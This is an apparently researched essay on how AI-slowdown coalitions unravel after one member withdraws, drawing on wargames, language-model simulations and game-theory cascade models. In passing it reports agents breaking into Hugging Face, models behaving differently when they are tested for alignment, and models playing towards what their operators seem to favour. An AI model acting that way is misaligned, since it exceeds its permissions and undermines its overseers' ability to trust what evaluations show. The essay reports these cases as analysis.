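The Singapore Agreement collapsed through a mix of secret and open defection. The United States defected by secretly allowing a breach. Alphabet broke the terms openly, though its player had meant to hide the research, and it never gave notice that it was leaving. China treated the breach as grounds for an attack. An announced withdrawal would have given the teams time to negotiate before anyone started the forbidden research, but nobody knows whether China would have attacked in that case.

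American elections in Intelligence Rising produce something closer to withdrawal. Every two turns, a dice roll decides who becomes president, taking into account events such as unrest or foreign interference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when power passes from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often abandons the previous strategy, and other states can no longer rely on American agreements. The extent of this change depends on how the players portray the new president. The facilitators describe the resulting loss of trust but don't record whether other members then left too, which is information a study of cascades would need.

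## Can language models replace the human players?

Language models can play a wargame from start to finish, but there is little evidence that they make the choices people would make. Researchers keep trying because human games take up many people's time, whereas a language model playing a person's role needs only computing time. Hogan and Brennen built software that plays HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, in under a minute on a consumer graphics card, while a small group of people may take twenty minutes or more.

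More runs make the results much more precise. Suppose that Birch leaves in 70% of the runs in which Alder has withdrawn and in 30% of the control runs. With ten runs of each version, the margin of error on that 40-point gap is about 40 points, and with a thousand of each it is about 4. But a thousand runs of one model are more like one person playing a thousand times than a thousand people playing once. If the model behaves unlike a real chief executive, extra runs will not correct that error.

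Models also make it easier to change one thing at a time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that this is hard with people, who have different backgrounds, perform better on some days than others, and are more eager to act in a game than in reality. They think even a well-funded project couldn't afford enough human runs to account for these differences. Human games are therefore an imperfect standard for judging models, though no better one is available.

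### How a language model plays

Snow Globe, the open-source system that Hogan and Brennen released in 2024, is an early example of software for open-ended games. Most earlier systems chose from a fixed menu of moves. In Snow Globe, a game goes through the following steps:

1. The organisers write a scenario and a "persona" for each player, such as a lawyer or a data scientist.
2. The software sends each player model its persona, a record of what that player knows so far and a question asking what it does in response. Players can have different records, which lets the game include secrets.
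3. Each model describes its plan in ordinary prose, without seeing the other players' plans for that turn.
4. Another model, acting as the control team, combines the plans into an account of what happens over the next month or year. Telling it to include unexpected consequences makes it add events that nobody ordered, such as riots.
5. That account joins the record, and the next turn begins.

The software randomises the models' replies, so no two runs are identical. People can take over any role, including the control team's.

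Hogan and Brennen tested the system on a dispute over a province between two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a "dove") or to pursue national aims even if that meant war (a "hawk"), and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 runs with a dove and a hawk, and 14 runs with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the increase to 14 is unlikely to be. The test shows that models act on the goals they receive, but it doesn't show whether they can portray a warlike person, because the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war.

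### A comparison with 107 experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same two-move game to people and to language models. The people were 107 experts with academic, government, military or intelligence backgrounds, playing in 21 teams. They advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had killed members of the militia and had to respond to China's reaction. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China then tried to escalate.

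Either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the whole discussion within a team of six, using backgrounds drawn from the real players' survey answers, and then gave the team's decisions. Ten such teams each faced all eight combinations of conditions, making 80 simulated games.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose 13 of the 21 possible actions. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. But 21 human teams are too few to reveal a small difference. If 10 of the 21 teams chose an action, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 26% to 70%. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore reflect a lack of data.

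The models did better at showing which conditions mattered. China's behaviour changed the decisions of people and of both models, while crew training did not affect any of them. The weapon's accuracy influenced the models, but people showed only a tendency that was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for using models to compare conditions, since a model could get the direction of an effect right even if it chose individual actions too often or too rarely.

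The simulated discussions were much less lifelike. Players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to each other, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. RAND's exercises were informative partly because ministers with the same briefing wanted incompatible things, and these models would not have reproduced that disagreement.

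Hogan and Brennen present their doves and hawks as evidence against Lamparth and colleagues' finding about player traits. The two results may be compatible, because the doves and hawks had explicit goals, while Lamparth and colleagues described people's characters. If models follow goals but ignore temperament, telling a model to maximise Birch's points could determine the outcome of the game, even though telling it that Birch's chief executive is loyal may have no effect.

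Even explicit goals can have odd effects. The president's priorities in the Taiwan game were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to GPT-3.5's briefing made it 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

### Newer comparisons

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Newer models are more capable, but that doesn't necessarily make them more like people. GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 but matched the experts on fewer actions.

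*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds two themes in earlier research: models resemble people in aggregate, and more capable models are more deterministic. GPT-4 reproduced the spread of human choices in games about trust, fairness and cooperation, though some studies found models more cooperative and altruistic than people. Excessive cooperation or determinism could mislead a study of coalitions. An overly cooperative model might stay in an agreement that people would leave, and a deterministic one would do nearly the same thing in every run.

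*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) is a more recent comparison with people. It gives six models and a group of MBA students the same briefings and lists of options in four geopolitical simulations. It compares how severe their choices are as well as whether they pick the same action, which is useful because two different moves can be equally aggressive. However, MBA students are a weaker standard than national security experts, so a model that makes similar choices to theirs may still play the role of a minister poorly.

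Game designers might also use models to represent people whom games usually leave out, such as the public in RAND's Societal Warfare games. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built simulated participants from survey data about members of a real public deliberation, and concludes that its results are a reason not to use them in place of the public in policy decisions.

### Payne's nuclear crises

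Payne's tournament had no human players, but it used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much newer than the models Lamparth and colleagues used. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move, then chose its signal and action. It had 30 options, from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without any ranking. Its record of older moves faded, except for serious betrayals. Occasionally the software replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the side responsible.

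Each model played 12 games against the others. Claude won 8, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. League and Dawson cite Payne's finding that tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the simulations. Full strategic attacks were rare, and threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

In Payne's game, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Withdrawal in this game means conceding to an opponent, so the result doesn't show whether a model would leave a coalition. In some scenarios, the models were warned that backing down could make allies defect one after another, but those allies appeared only in the scenario text and no model played them.

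Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study has not been peer reviewed. The lack of human players for comparison is a bigger problem. Under the same rules, people might have used nuclear weapons in 20% of games or in 90%, and only the first figure would make the models look unusually aggressive. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

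### The model or the game?

Researchers disagree about why models escalate, but some blame the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think it contains much more reasoning in favour of escalation than about how to avoid it. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the Taiwan game with Lamparth, also suspects the training data. The Decoder quotes her as saying "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general famous for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons. When her team compared models with human experts, the models were readier to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second.

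League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives matter more. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own aims. The states avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

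League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their first two versions differed from Payne's game in at least two ways: the models had no set goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. A better test would run all four combinations of these conditions, hundreds of times each. Repeating it with models trained on different data would help test the other explanation. Both explanations could be partly right, since a goal such as winning a dispute may bring out habits the model learned from its training data.

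### An AI Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute tested ChatGPT 4.0 as a wargame opponent, with the model playing Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. The model's instructions weighted the influence of various Russian institutions and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home.

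When Norway tried to board the platform, the model playing Russia responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged film footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression. The protest and the footage split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Wolfe concludes that an AI adversary could show where the members of an alliance disagree under pressure. This seems promising for coalition research, because people still make the members' decisions and the model only supplies the outside threat. But no human team played Russia for comparison, so nobody knows whether one would have divided the attachés more.

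Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model's behaviour coherent and its preference for ambiguous, deniable moves realistic. But they found it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step, and the Russia it played had no corruption, delays or garbled information. The model also made factual mistakes. For example, it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, and the Latvian attaché pointed this out during play.

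Payne's models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, while this model never used them or threatened to. The models, scenarios and instructions all differed, and Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty for escalation. That fits League and Dawson's suspicion that a game's design accounts for much of what looks like a model's character.

The experts could judge only whether the moves seemed plausible, not whether Moscow would make them. They also knew that they were assessing an AI's moves. In a fairer test, they would read moves by the model and by a human team without knowing which was which.

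### Language models as umpires

Language models can also judge a game. According to War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, a few of the college's seminars recently used them to judge games faster, after earlier games with strict rules and slow judging had produced mixed results.

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They sort games by how much freedom the players and, separately, the adjudicator have. Both have a great deal in a matrix game and none beyond the rules in chess. They think language models have most to offer in open-ended games, but can also most easily introduce bias or escalate for no good reason in them. The danger grows when AI is both player and adjudicator, because fewer people are there to notice these problems.

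One model might play both Norland and Birch and also decide whether Norland's demand for electricity records exposes Birch's secret training. If the model wrongly treats such records as always revealing large training runs, that error will shape the demand, Birch's defence and the verdict every time the game is run.

Hogan and Brennen also report that their control model sometimes invents plans the players never made. In the slowdown game, an invented notice of withdrawal would corrupt the main measurement, which is another reason to settle departures and inspections by fixed rules and use the model only to describe the results. In *Thumb on the scale*, the AI judges were also more consistent when they started from a rulebook's odds.

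### Objections to language-model players

Matlin and colleagues list six safety considerations for using language models in wargames. Models tend to escalate, pick up biases in training, lose track of events in long games, respond strongly to small changes in their instructions, agree too readily with their users, and give explanations that may not reflect what produced their choices.

The reasons players give for their decisions matter particularly in studying coalitions, where why a member leaves is as important as the fact that it left. If a model playing Cedar, a coalition member, writes that it left because it no longer trusted the inspectors, the organisers shouldn't assume that this is the true reason. They can rerun the game with more reliable inspectors and see whether Cedar leaves less often. People also misreport their reasons, but organisers can't rerun a game with the same people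 and no memory of having played it.

The tendency to agree is harder to fix. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Matlin and colleagues warn that this can make it difficult for a model to play an adversary without these traits. A model could also miss weaknesses in a plan because its operators seem to favour the plan. If the organisers' briefing implies that they expect a slowdown to collapse, the model may play towards that outcome.

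Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game as an expert does. She argues that professional games model how people decide, and that people are odd: they hold grudges against the facilitator, prefer some players to others, forget things, and have far less knowledge to draw on than a model. Players also understand why they are playing. She writes that models may treat a game as a problem to solve by any means, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and she doesn't trust them to keep a secret.

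Some of these differences matter less than others. Payne imitated forgetfulness by letting old moves fade from the record, although he had to decide what the models would forget. A grudge against the facilitator would be a nuisance in an experiment on withdrawal, but a grudge between two coalition members may explain why one refuses a deal that would benefit both. Cohen's argument is strongest for games meant to draw out what experts know, because an official who objects that her ministry would never accept an inspection may be reporting something that isn't in the training data.

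### Testing the models themselves

Some researchers reply that their games were never meant to imitate people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to examine how features such as communication and time horizons affect conflict, without claiming that models behave as leaders or states do. Such a study can show that a mechanism works among these models, which makes the mechanism a candidate for testing on people.

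Other games stress-test the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame that measured how readily five off-the-shelf models escalate, on the grounds that many governments are considering AI agents for military and diplomatic decisions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) applies the same approach to a fictional crisis over Greenland. A stress test can reveal dangerous behaviour without human players, but only a comparison with humans can show whether the model is worse than the officials it would advise.

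A stress test can still mislead if models behave differently in games than in real use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that a model's judgements about war can also depend on whether it is being tested. A model that launches missiles in a game might refuse to recommend them to a real minister, and good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

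League and Dawson argue that since AI will probably inform national security decisions at every level, games should include it in the role it would actually have. Snow Globe already lets a human player consult a staff of AI assistants. In the slowdown game, the organisers could give an AI adviser to some of Norland's ministers, chosen at random. Comparing them with the other ministers would show whether the advice makes ministers quicker to give up on the agreement, and people would still make the decisions.

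League and Dawson also want researchers to calibrate AI players and the games they play in. For the slowdown game, the organisers could give models the same packets as twenty human groups and compare who leaves and when. They could then change one rule, such as the chance that an inspection finds secret training, have the models play the new version, and record the predicted effect before people play it. If several of these predictions proved correct, models could help choose which versions are worth the cost of human players. Even without that evidence, a few hundred cheap runs could reveal a loophole in the rules or an ambiguous role sheet before people play.

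## How does one member's withdrawal spread through a coalition?

An open withdrawal can lead other members to leave by changing what they gain from staying, what they must contribute, what they believe and how much blame they would face for leaving. It can also lead the remaining members to cooperate more closely. Most of what researchers know about this is theoretical. Nearly all the broken agreements in Intelligence Rising involved secret breaches, and no published AI game appears to compare runs with and without an open withdrawal.

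In a cascade, each departure makes the next more likely. Several departures close together may instead have a common cause. Suppose an outside startup releases a model far stronger than any that coalition members are allowed to train, and three members leave within a month. Each might have left even if the other two had stayed.

### Competitive pressure

A developer that leaves a slowdown can train stronger models and take customers from those that stay, so the remaining developers in the invented slowdown game earn less once Alder has left. States may also fear a lasting military disadvantage.

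*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pressure on one of two countries after the other has broken a joint pause. It can restart its own AI development or keep waiting. Restarting gives it a share of the strategic advantage that AI brings, but costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. In the paper's illustrative example, the strategic advantage is worth 4, and two racing countries would split it equally. Each country also has 1 unit of value that doesn't depend on the race. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do, and racing costs 0.6 more than waiting. For the second country, the comparison is:

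gain from restarting = (1 − 0.4) × 2 = 1.2

cost of restarting = 0.6 + (0.4 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8

The member therefore restarts. If the strategic advantage were worth less than about 2.7, the member would do better to wait. The paper acknowledges that its figure for the advantage is not based on evidence, so whether a member follows may depend on a guess that nobody can check. The calculation is the same if the first country leaves openly instead of cheating.

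Other models give members more reason to stay. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how harmful uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for pausing to be in a state's own interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm can benefit from pausing alone because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. So if one member leaves a slowdown, the others may not need to speed up in response. But this depends on the departing member recognising the danger in time, and the first to leave may well be the one least worried about it.

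### Money and enforcement

Members often share the cost of inspections, research or sanctions. If a member that pays 40% of the budget leaves and the others keep the same programme, their combined bill rises by two-thirds. They can cut the programme instead, but weaker inspections make cheating easier and give honest members less reason to stay.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, the study of a fictional crisis over Greenland, has a formula for this problem. It describes a NATO member deciding whether to help enforce a rule against one ally coercing another:

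value of joining = value of the rule − cost of enforcement / (n + 1) + value of helping a partner

value of staying out = benefit of avoiding a confrontation − shame × n / N

Here n is the number of other members enforcing the rule and N is the size of the alliance. Suppose the alliance has six members, the rule is worth 3, enforcement costs 6 in total, helping a partner is worth 1, avoiding a confrontation is worth 3 and the most shame a member can feel is 2. If three others are enforcing the rule, joining is worth 2.5 and staying out is worth 2, so the member joins. If only two are, joining is worth 2 and staying out about 2.3, so it stays out. This member's threshold is therefore three, and if exactly three others are enforcing the rule, one departure would make it stay out. The paper also gives a simplified formula for the threshold, but it would give four with these numbers, so comparing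 the two values directly is safer.

### What an exit reveals

The member that leaves may know something the others don't. Suppose that they think there is a 20% chance that someone in the coalition is cheating. They also think Alder would leave with a probability of 60% if it knew of cheating and 10% if there were none. When Alder leaves, they should raise their estimate to 60%:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

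Now suppose Birch leaves only because Alder did. Birch's departure adds no evidence of cheating, but Cedar can't see why Birch left. If Cedar treats the second departure as independent evidence of the same strength, its estimate rises to 90%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It can make a coalition fall apart even when only one member, or none, had grounds for suspicion.

Alder could reduce the damage by giving a reason that others can verify, such as a merger. Announcing a change in business plans would help less, because a developer that had discovered cheating might make the same announcement to avoid a dispute.

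### Political cover

The first member to leave usually takes most of the blame. Members that leave later can claim that the agreement was already dead, or that they could not be expected to restrain themselves while a rival raced ahead. The Greenland formula includes a version of this effect, because the shame of staying out shrinks as fewer members enforce the rule.

One member's withdrawal can make leaving less embarrassing for the others, which matters most for members that already want to leave. A government that privately dislikes a slowdown may stay in the coalition because its voters support the slowdown, then leave within days of another state's withdrawal. An observer might wrongly conclude that the first withdrawal changed that government's mind.

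### When the others close ranks

An exit can also make the coalition more valuable to its remaining members. If Alder starts training a dangerous model, Norland and Sudland may want more inspections, shared defences and a common policy towards Alder. The remaining members might also punish Alder to discourage others from following, or pay a wavering member to stay, as the rules of the slowdown game allow.

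One member can make joint resistance easier by acting first. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* interprets Denmark's 2025 commitment of 42 billion kroner (about $6 billion) to Arctic and North Atlantic defence as an example. By paying part of the cost, Denmark reduces the number of other allies needed to make resistance worthwhile. This is only an interpretation, because Denmark would have had reasons to defend the region even if no ally was likely to join.

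Some members can strengthen their support for a coalition while others leave. For example, the two states might double the inspectorate's budget in the same turn that Birch gives notice. A study that counted only departures would miss the budget increase.

### Internal stability

Economists have a standard test of whether anyone wants to leave in the first place. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving. D'Aspremont and colleagues set out the test in 1983 for cartels, groups of firms that cooperate to keep prices high, and Scott Barrett applied it to environmental treaties in 1994. For every member, it requires that:

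payoff inside the coalition ≥ payoff outside, after the coalition has adjusted to its departure

A companion test, external stability, requires that no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose seven developers can each choose to restrain themselves. A developer that does so loses 2.5 points, but every developer, including that one, gains 1 point from the lower risk. If all seven show restraint, each ends up with 4.5 points. But a developer that leaves while the other six continue gets 6, so the coalition of seven is unstable. A coalition of four is also unstable, because each member gets 1.5 points and would get 3 by leaving.

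Once the coalition has shrunk to three members, it is stable because each member knows that leaving would end it. Each of the three gets half a point. If one left, the other two would each lose half a point by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver would get nothing. In the larger coalition, by contrast, each member can leave and rely on the others to carry on.

Barrett was similarly pessimistic about treaties. In his model, a treaty can keep many members when cooperation would achieve little more than countries acting separately, but it tends to keep only a few when the possible gains are large. The simple model leaves out side payments, trade penalties and other incentives, which can improve on this result.

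A coalition is internally stable if no member expects to gain by leaving. In practice, a member might also leave after an election, a takeover or a misjudgement, and even an internally stable coalition can fall apart completely after one such unexpected exit.

### A cascade among seven developers

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of such chain reactions in 1978. In his best-known example, each person joins a riot once enough others have. For a coalition, the rule works in reverse, and a member stays only while enough others do.

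Suppose that seven developers will each stay in a coalition only if it has at least a certain number of other members: 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. Each starts with six others, so all of them stay. Then the developer that needs no others leaves for an unrelated reason, perhaps a change of owner.

| Round | Others each member still has | Who leaves | Members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 6 | The developer that needs 0 | 6 |
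| 1 | 5 | The two that need 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | The two that need 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | The one that needs 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | The one that needs 1 | 0 |

If the two most demanding developers need five others instead of six, nobody follows the first exit, because each of the remaining six still has five others. The average threshold falls only from 3.6 to 3.3, but the result changes from total collapse to no further departures. A survey of members' average commitment would not have revealed this difference. The coalition is still fragile. Any second departure would leave each remaining member with only four others, and the coalition would collapse.

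The damage also depends on who leaves first, and losing a committed member can do more harm than losing a reluctant one. With the original thresholds, if one of the two most demanding developers leaves first, four others follow. The developer that needs no other members stays, which is enough to keep the developer that needs one, so the coalition survives with two members.

Granovetter's model leaves out that members rarely know each other's thresholds, that their own may change if someone offers them money or the technology advances, and that they can look ahead. A developer that needs three others to stay might foresee the coalition's collapse and either leave in the first round or use that round to persuade the two most demanding members to stay. The private questionnaire after each turn could ask players how many others they would need, and organisers could then check whether players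 leave when fewer than that remain.

### Counting computing power

A rule that counts members gives the exit of a small laboratory the same weight as the exit of the largest developer. Weighting members by their share of computing power might be more realistic, because computing power limits how quickly a member could pull ahead after leaving.

Suppose seven developers hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the coalition's original computing power. Each stays only while the other remaining members together hold at least 50% of the original total. If a developer with 5% leaves, the rest stay, because each one's partners still hold at least 55%. If the largest leaves, the developers with 20% and 15% follow, because their remaining partners hold only 40% and 45%. The last four members hold only 25% between them, so they leave too.

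The largest developer is the easiest to lose because its own computing power doesn't count towards what it needs from others. Its partners start with 60% of the computing power. If the developer with 15% leaves, the remaining partners hold only 45%, so the largest leaves too and the coalition collapses. The coalition would also end if either of the other two biggest developers left first, but no one else would leave if any one of the four smallest did. If members counted partners instead of computing power, and each needed at least half of the other six to stay, no single exit would cause another.

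Computing power isn't always the right measure of a member's importance. Members of a shared inspectorate might care more about who pays for it or whose territory the inspectors can enter, so a small state that hosts many data centres could matter more than a large developer. Designers should choose the weights before play, because after a collapse it is easy to find a measure that makes the first member to leave look indispensable.

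### How an agreement's design affects the first defector

The terms of an agreement also affect how much a member gains by breaking it first. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine agreements that rely on a special processor attached to each AI chip. In a verification-only agreement, the processor proves what the chip has been doing, and the parties decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor prevents the chip from doing forbidden work.

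They model two rival powers, either of which might secretly defect. Once the other side discovers this, it also abandons the agreement, and the two race. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race is worth nothing, neither side gains by defecting as long as:

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

W is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, and P is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, the agreement is stable if P is below 74%. If W rises to 2, that limit falls to 56%. A higher risk of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable.

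Aarne and Petrie also state that if D is greater than 1/W, the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning. This seems to be an error, because the threshold that follows from their inequality is 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 4, the catastrophe risk has to exceed 75%, not the 25% given by the published formula.

They expect verification-only agreements to give the first defector a smaller advantage. Once the others detect a breach, they can immediately use their own chips for forbidden purposes, which keeps P fairly close to 50%. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that finds a way around the rules could build a longer lead while its rivals' chips are still locked.

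But because members can respond quickly, a verification-only agreement could also unravel suddenly. All its members own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breach could start a very fast race. The design makes defection less tempting, but it may make the collapse worse if a member defects anyway. Aarne and Petrie add that this danger could discourage defection, provided the members recognise it.

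Their model concerns secret defection, but it can be adapted to open withdrawal. If a member announces its exit and its rival can restart at the same moment, neither has a head start, so P is 50%. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, leaving is then the better choice only if winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as keeping the agreement. On these assumptions, an open exit is less tempting than a secret breach with a good chance of success. The model has only two players, though, so it has no third member who could follow the first out or help hold the agreement together.

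A ruleset-based agreement could also give a departing member power over the rest. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major party has to sign each update to the rules, and chips lock if their current rules expire. A party that had already freed its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group of parties extend the existing rules. A sensible treaty would also cancel a member's right to sign as soon as it leaves.

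### The Greenland simulation

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* used language models to test its ideas about enforcement. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. They completed 3,604 five-round games. In each round, each of the six players chose one of eight actions, and all chose simultaneously. The paper counts four of these actions as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave or weaken an alliance.

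The wording of the scenario greatly affected how often models escalated. In the English-language games, they escalated in 10.7% of their moves under the basic scenario, 10.9% when the scenario emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, and 28.6% when it emphasised possible American coercion. All eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, although Claude Opus 4.7 changed very little.

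The result closest to the question of cascades comes from comparing games with and without instructions for Russia to act as a "spoiler", a player that benefits from division and disrupts cooperation. Models escalated in 16.1% of moves with the spoiler and 22.2% without it, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that a spoiler would push the others below the critical mass needed for enforcement and so increase escalation. The paper suggests that a visible troublemaker led the other players to show restraint and appeal to international institutions.

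That would be an example of closing ranks, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. Russia isn't a member of NATO, and its new instructions didn't make anyone leave. The measured rate also includes Russia's own moves, which make up about a sixth of the total. If the new instructions had reduced Russia's escalation by 37 percentage points, that would account for the whole difference even if nobody else had changed.

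In the paper's theory, the critical mass is made up of NATO members that each decide separately whether to help. In the simulation, one model played NATO as a whole, and only the United States, Denmark and Canada had separate players, so the simulation couldn't show most of the allies joining or leaving one by one. The paper reports that games with military posturing in the first round tended to become more aggressive, while games that began with friendly offers stayed cooperative. Early moves may influence later ones, but an aggressive model or a coercive scenario could also produce both the early and the later aggression.

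Some of the data did not come from language models. The archive contains 3,615 files, including 11 reruns, and the paper classifies 2,185 as real games, 1,160 as the output of stand-in software and 270 as uncertain. None of the games in Danish or Chinese counts as real. About 15% of the English sample, which produced the spoiler result, is stand-in output or uncertain. In about a fifth of the English games, a connection to a model also failed at least once, and the software entered a friendly offer for that model.

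These problems matter even more for another of the paper's main findings, that the United States gained concessions without coercion in 58 of 3,080 games. Of those 58 games, 49 were in Danish or Chinese. The difference of six percentage points in the spoiler comparison may remain in a cleaner analysis, but the paper's extremely small p-value overstates the certainty because the paper treats 77,137 moves as independent, although up to 30 come from the same game. The simulation measures escalation in a crisis, so even a perfect version could not show whether one member's withdrawal makes others leave.

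### A human game about leaving NATO

In one wargame, human players faced a member's open withdrawal from a military alliance. In July 2019, the German foundation Körber-Stiftung and the International Institute for Strategic Studies brought senior experts and officials to Berlin to play advisers to the governments of France, Germany, Poland, Britain and the United States. Körber-Stiftung's *European Security in Crisis* describes the scenario, which begins in February 2021 when the United States announces that it will leave NATO. In May, an armed group with Russian support occupies the parliament of a NATO member in the western Balkans. By November, American forces have left Europe, and Russia is threatening the continent with new missiles.

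At first, most European teams tried to persuade the United States to come back, and were willing to offer previously unthinkable concessions on trade and energy. They took the initiative on their own defence only after the crises had worsened and they realised the US decision was final. *European Security in Crisis* (Fix and Giegerich, 2019), written by two of the organisers, draws the uncomfortable conclusion that threatening to abandon NATO might bring results. If a coalition rewards one member for threatening to leave, others may be encouraged to make the same threat.

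The exit also created rival camps. The Polish team didn't trust Europe to defend Poland and wanted its own arrangement with the United States. The British team kept such a deal in reserve, while the French and German teams tried to prevent separate deals. An AI coalition could divide in a similar way. If Alder left the slowdown and offered Birch access to its most powerful models, Birch might be tempted to follow even if it didn't want to train such models itself.

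Most teams also expected the remaining allies to struggle to invoke Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence, over the Balkan crisis. They preferred consultations, sanctions and action by smaller groups of willing countries. NATO would still have existed, but its central promise would have been less believable. A study of an AI coalition should therefore measure whether members still enforce its terms, as well as whether they have formally left.

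The teams also showed signs of solidarity. Every team rejected Russia's offers to resolve the crises in return for concessions on European security. No team gave up on collective defence, but they disagreed about who should organise it. The German, Polish and British teams wanted to keep NATO's command structure, while the French team, which considered NATO dead without the United States, wanted a new alliance built around the European Union.

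Some of these reactions reflect how much the alliance depended on the member that left. Europe lacked air and missile defences that would have taken years to build. The equipment on the institute's list of selected shortages would cost between $220 billion and $271 billion. An AI coalition might depend less on any one developer, unless that developer supplied most of its computing power or safety research.

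This was a single game with no comparison run, so the teams might have disagreed just as much about the Balkan crisis if the United States had stayed. The withdrawal and the Russian threats were also in the same script, so the game can't show which of them divided the Europeans or made them reject Russia's offers. Only five countries had teams, and the Balkan state under attack wasn't one of them. Körber-Stiftung held a related game about a loss of American support in June 2022, with participants from France, Germany, Poland and Britain. According to Fleck, Fix and Kelemen, one question it raised was whether Britain and France could step in for the United States. That game also had no comparison version in which American support continued.

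### Testing the channels separately

Some AI simulations allow a member to turn against its coalition. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), language models play countries before the world wars and can form public or secret alliances, then betray them. Its designers wanted to study how wars begin, and betrayal is one of many possible moves.

The slowdown game centres on an exit, but its current rules would mostly test competitive pressure. The chance that an inspection succeeds doesn't fall when Alder leaves, and the penalty for leaving is the same for the first team as for the last. Organisers could change one rule at a time to learn more about the other channels.

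| Channel | Change to the game | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Alder leaves and closes its AI business, so the others lose no customers | Fewer teams follow |
| Money and enforcement | Inspections become less likely to succeed after Alder leaves | More teams follow |
| Information | Everyone knows that a coin toss decided whether Alder would leave | Fewer teams follow |
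| Political cover | The cost of leaving falls from 4 points to 2 after the first exit | More teams follow |

The coin toss is especially useful because a random departure gives the other teams no information about what Alder knows. If just as many teams follow as when Alder chooses to leave, they probably aren't leaving out of fear that Alder knows something they don't.

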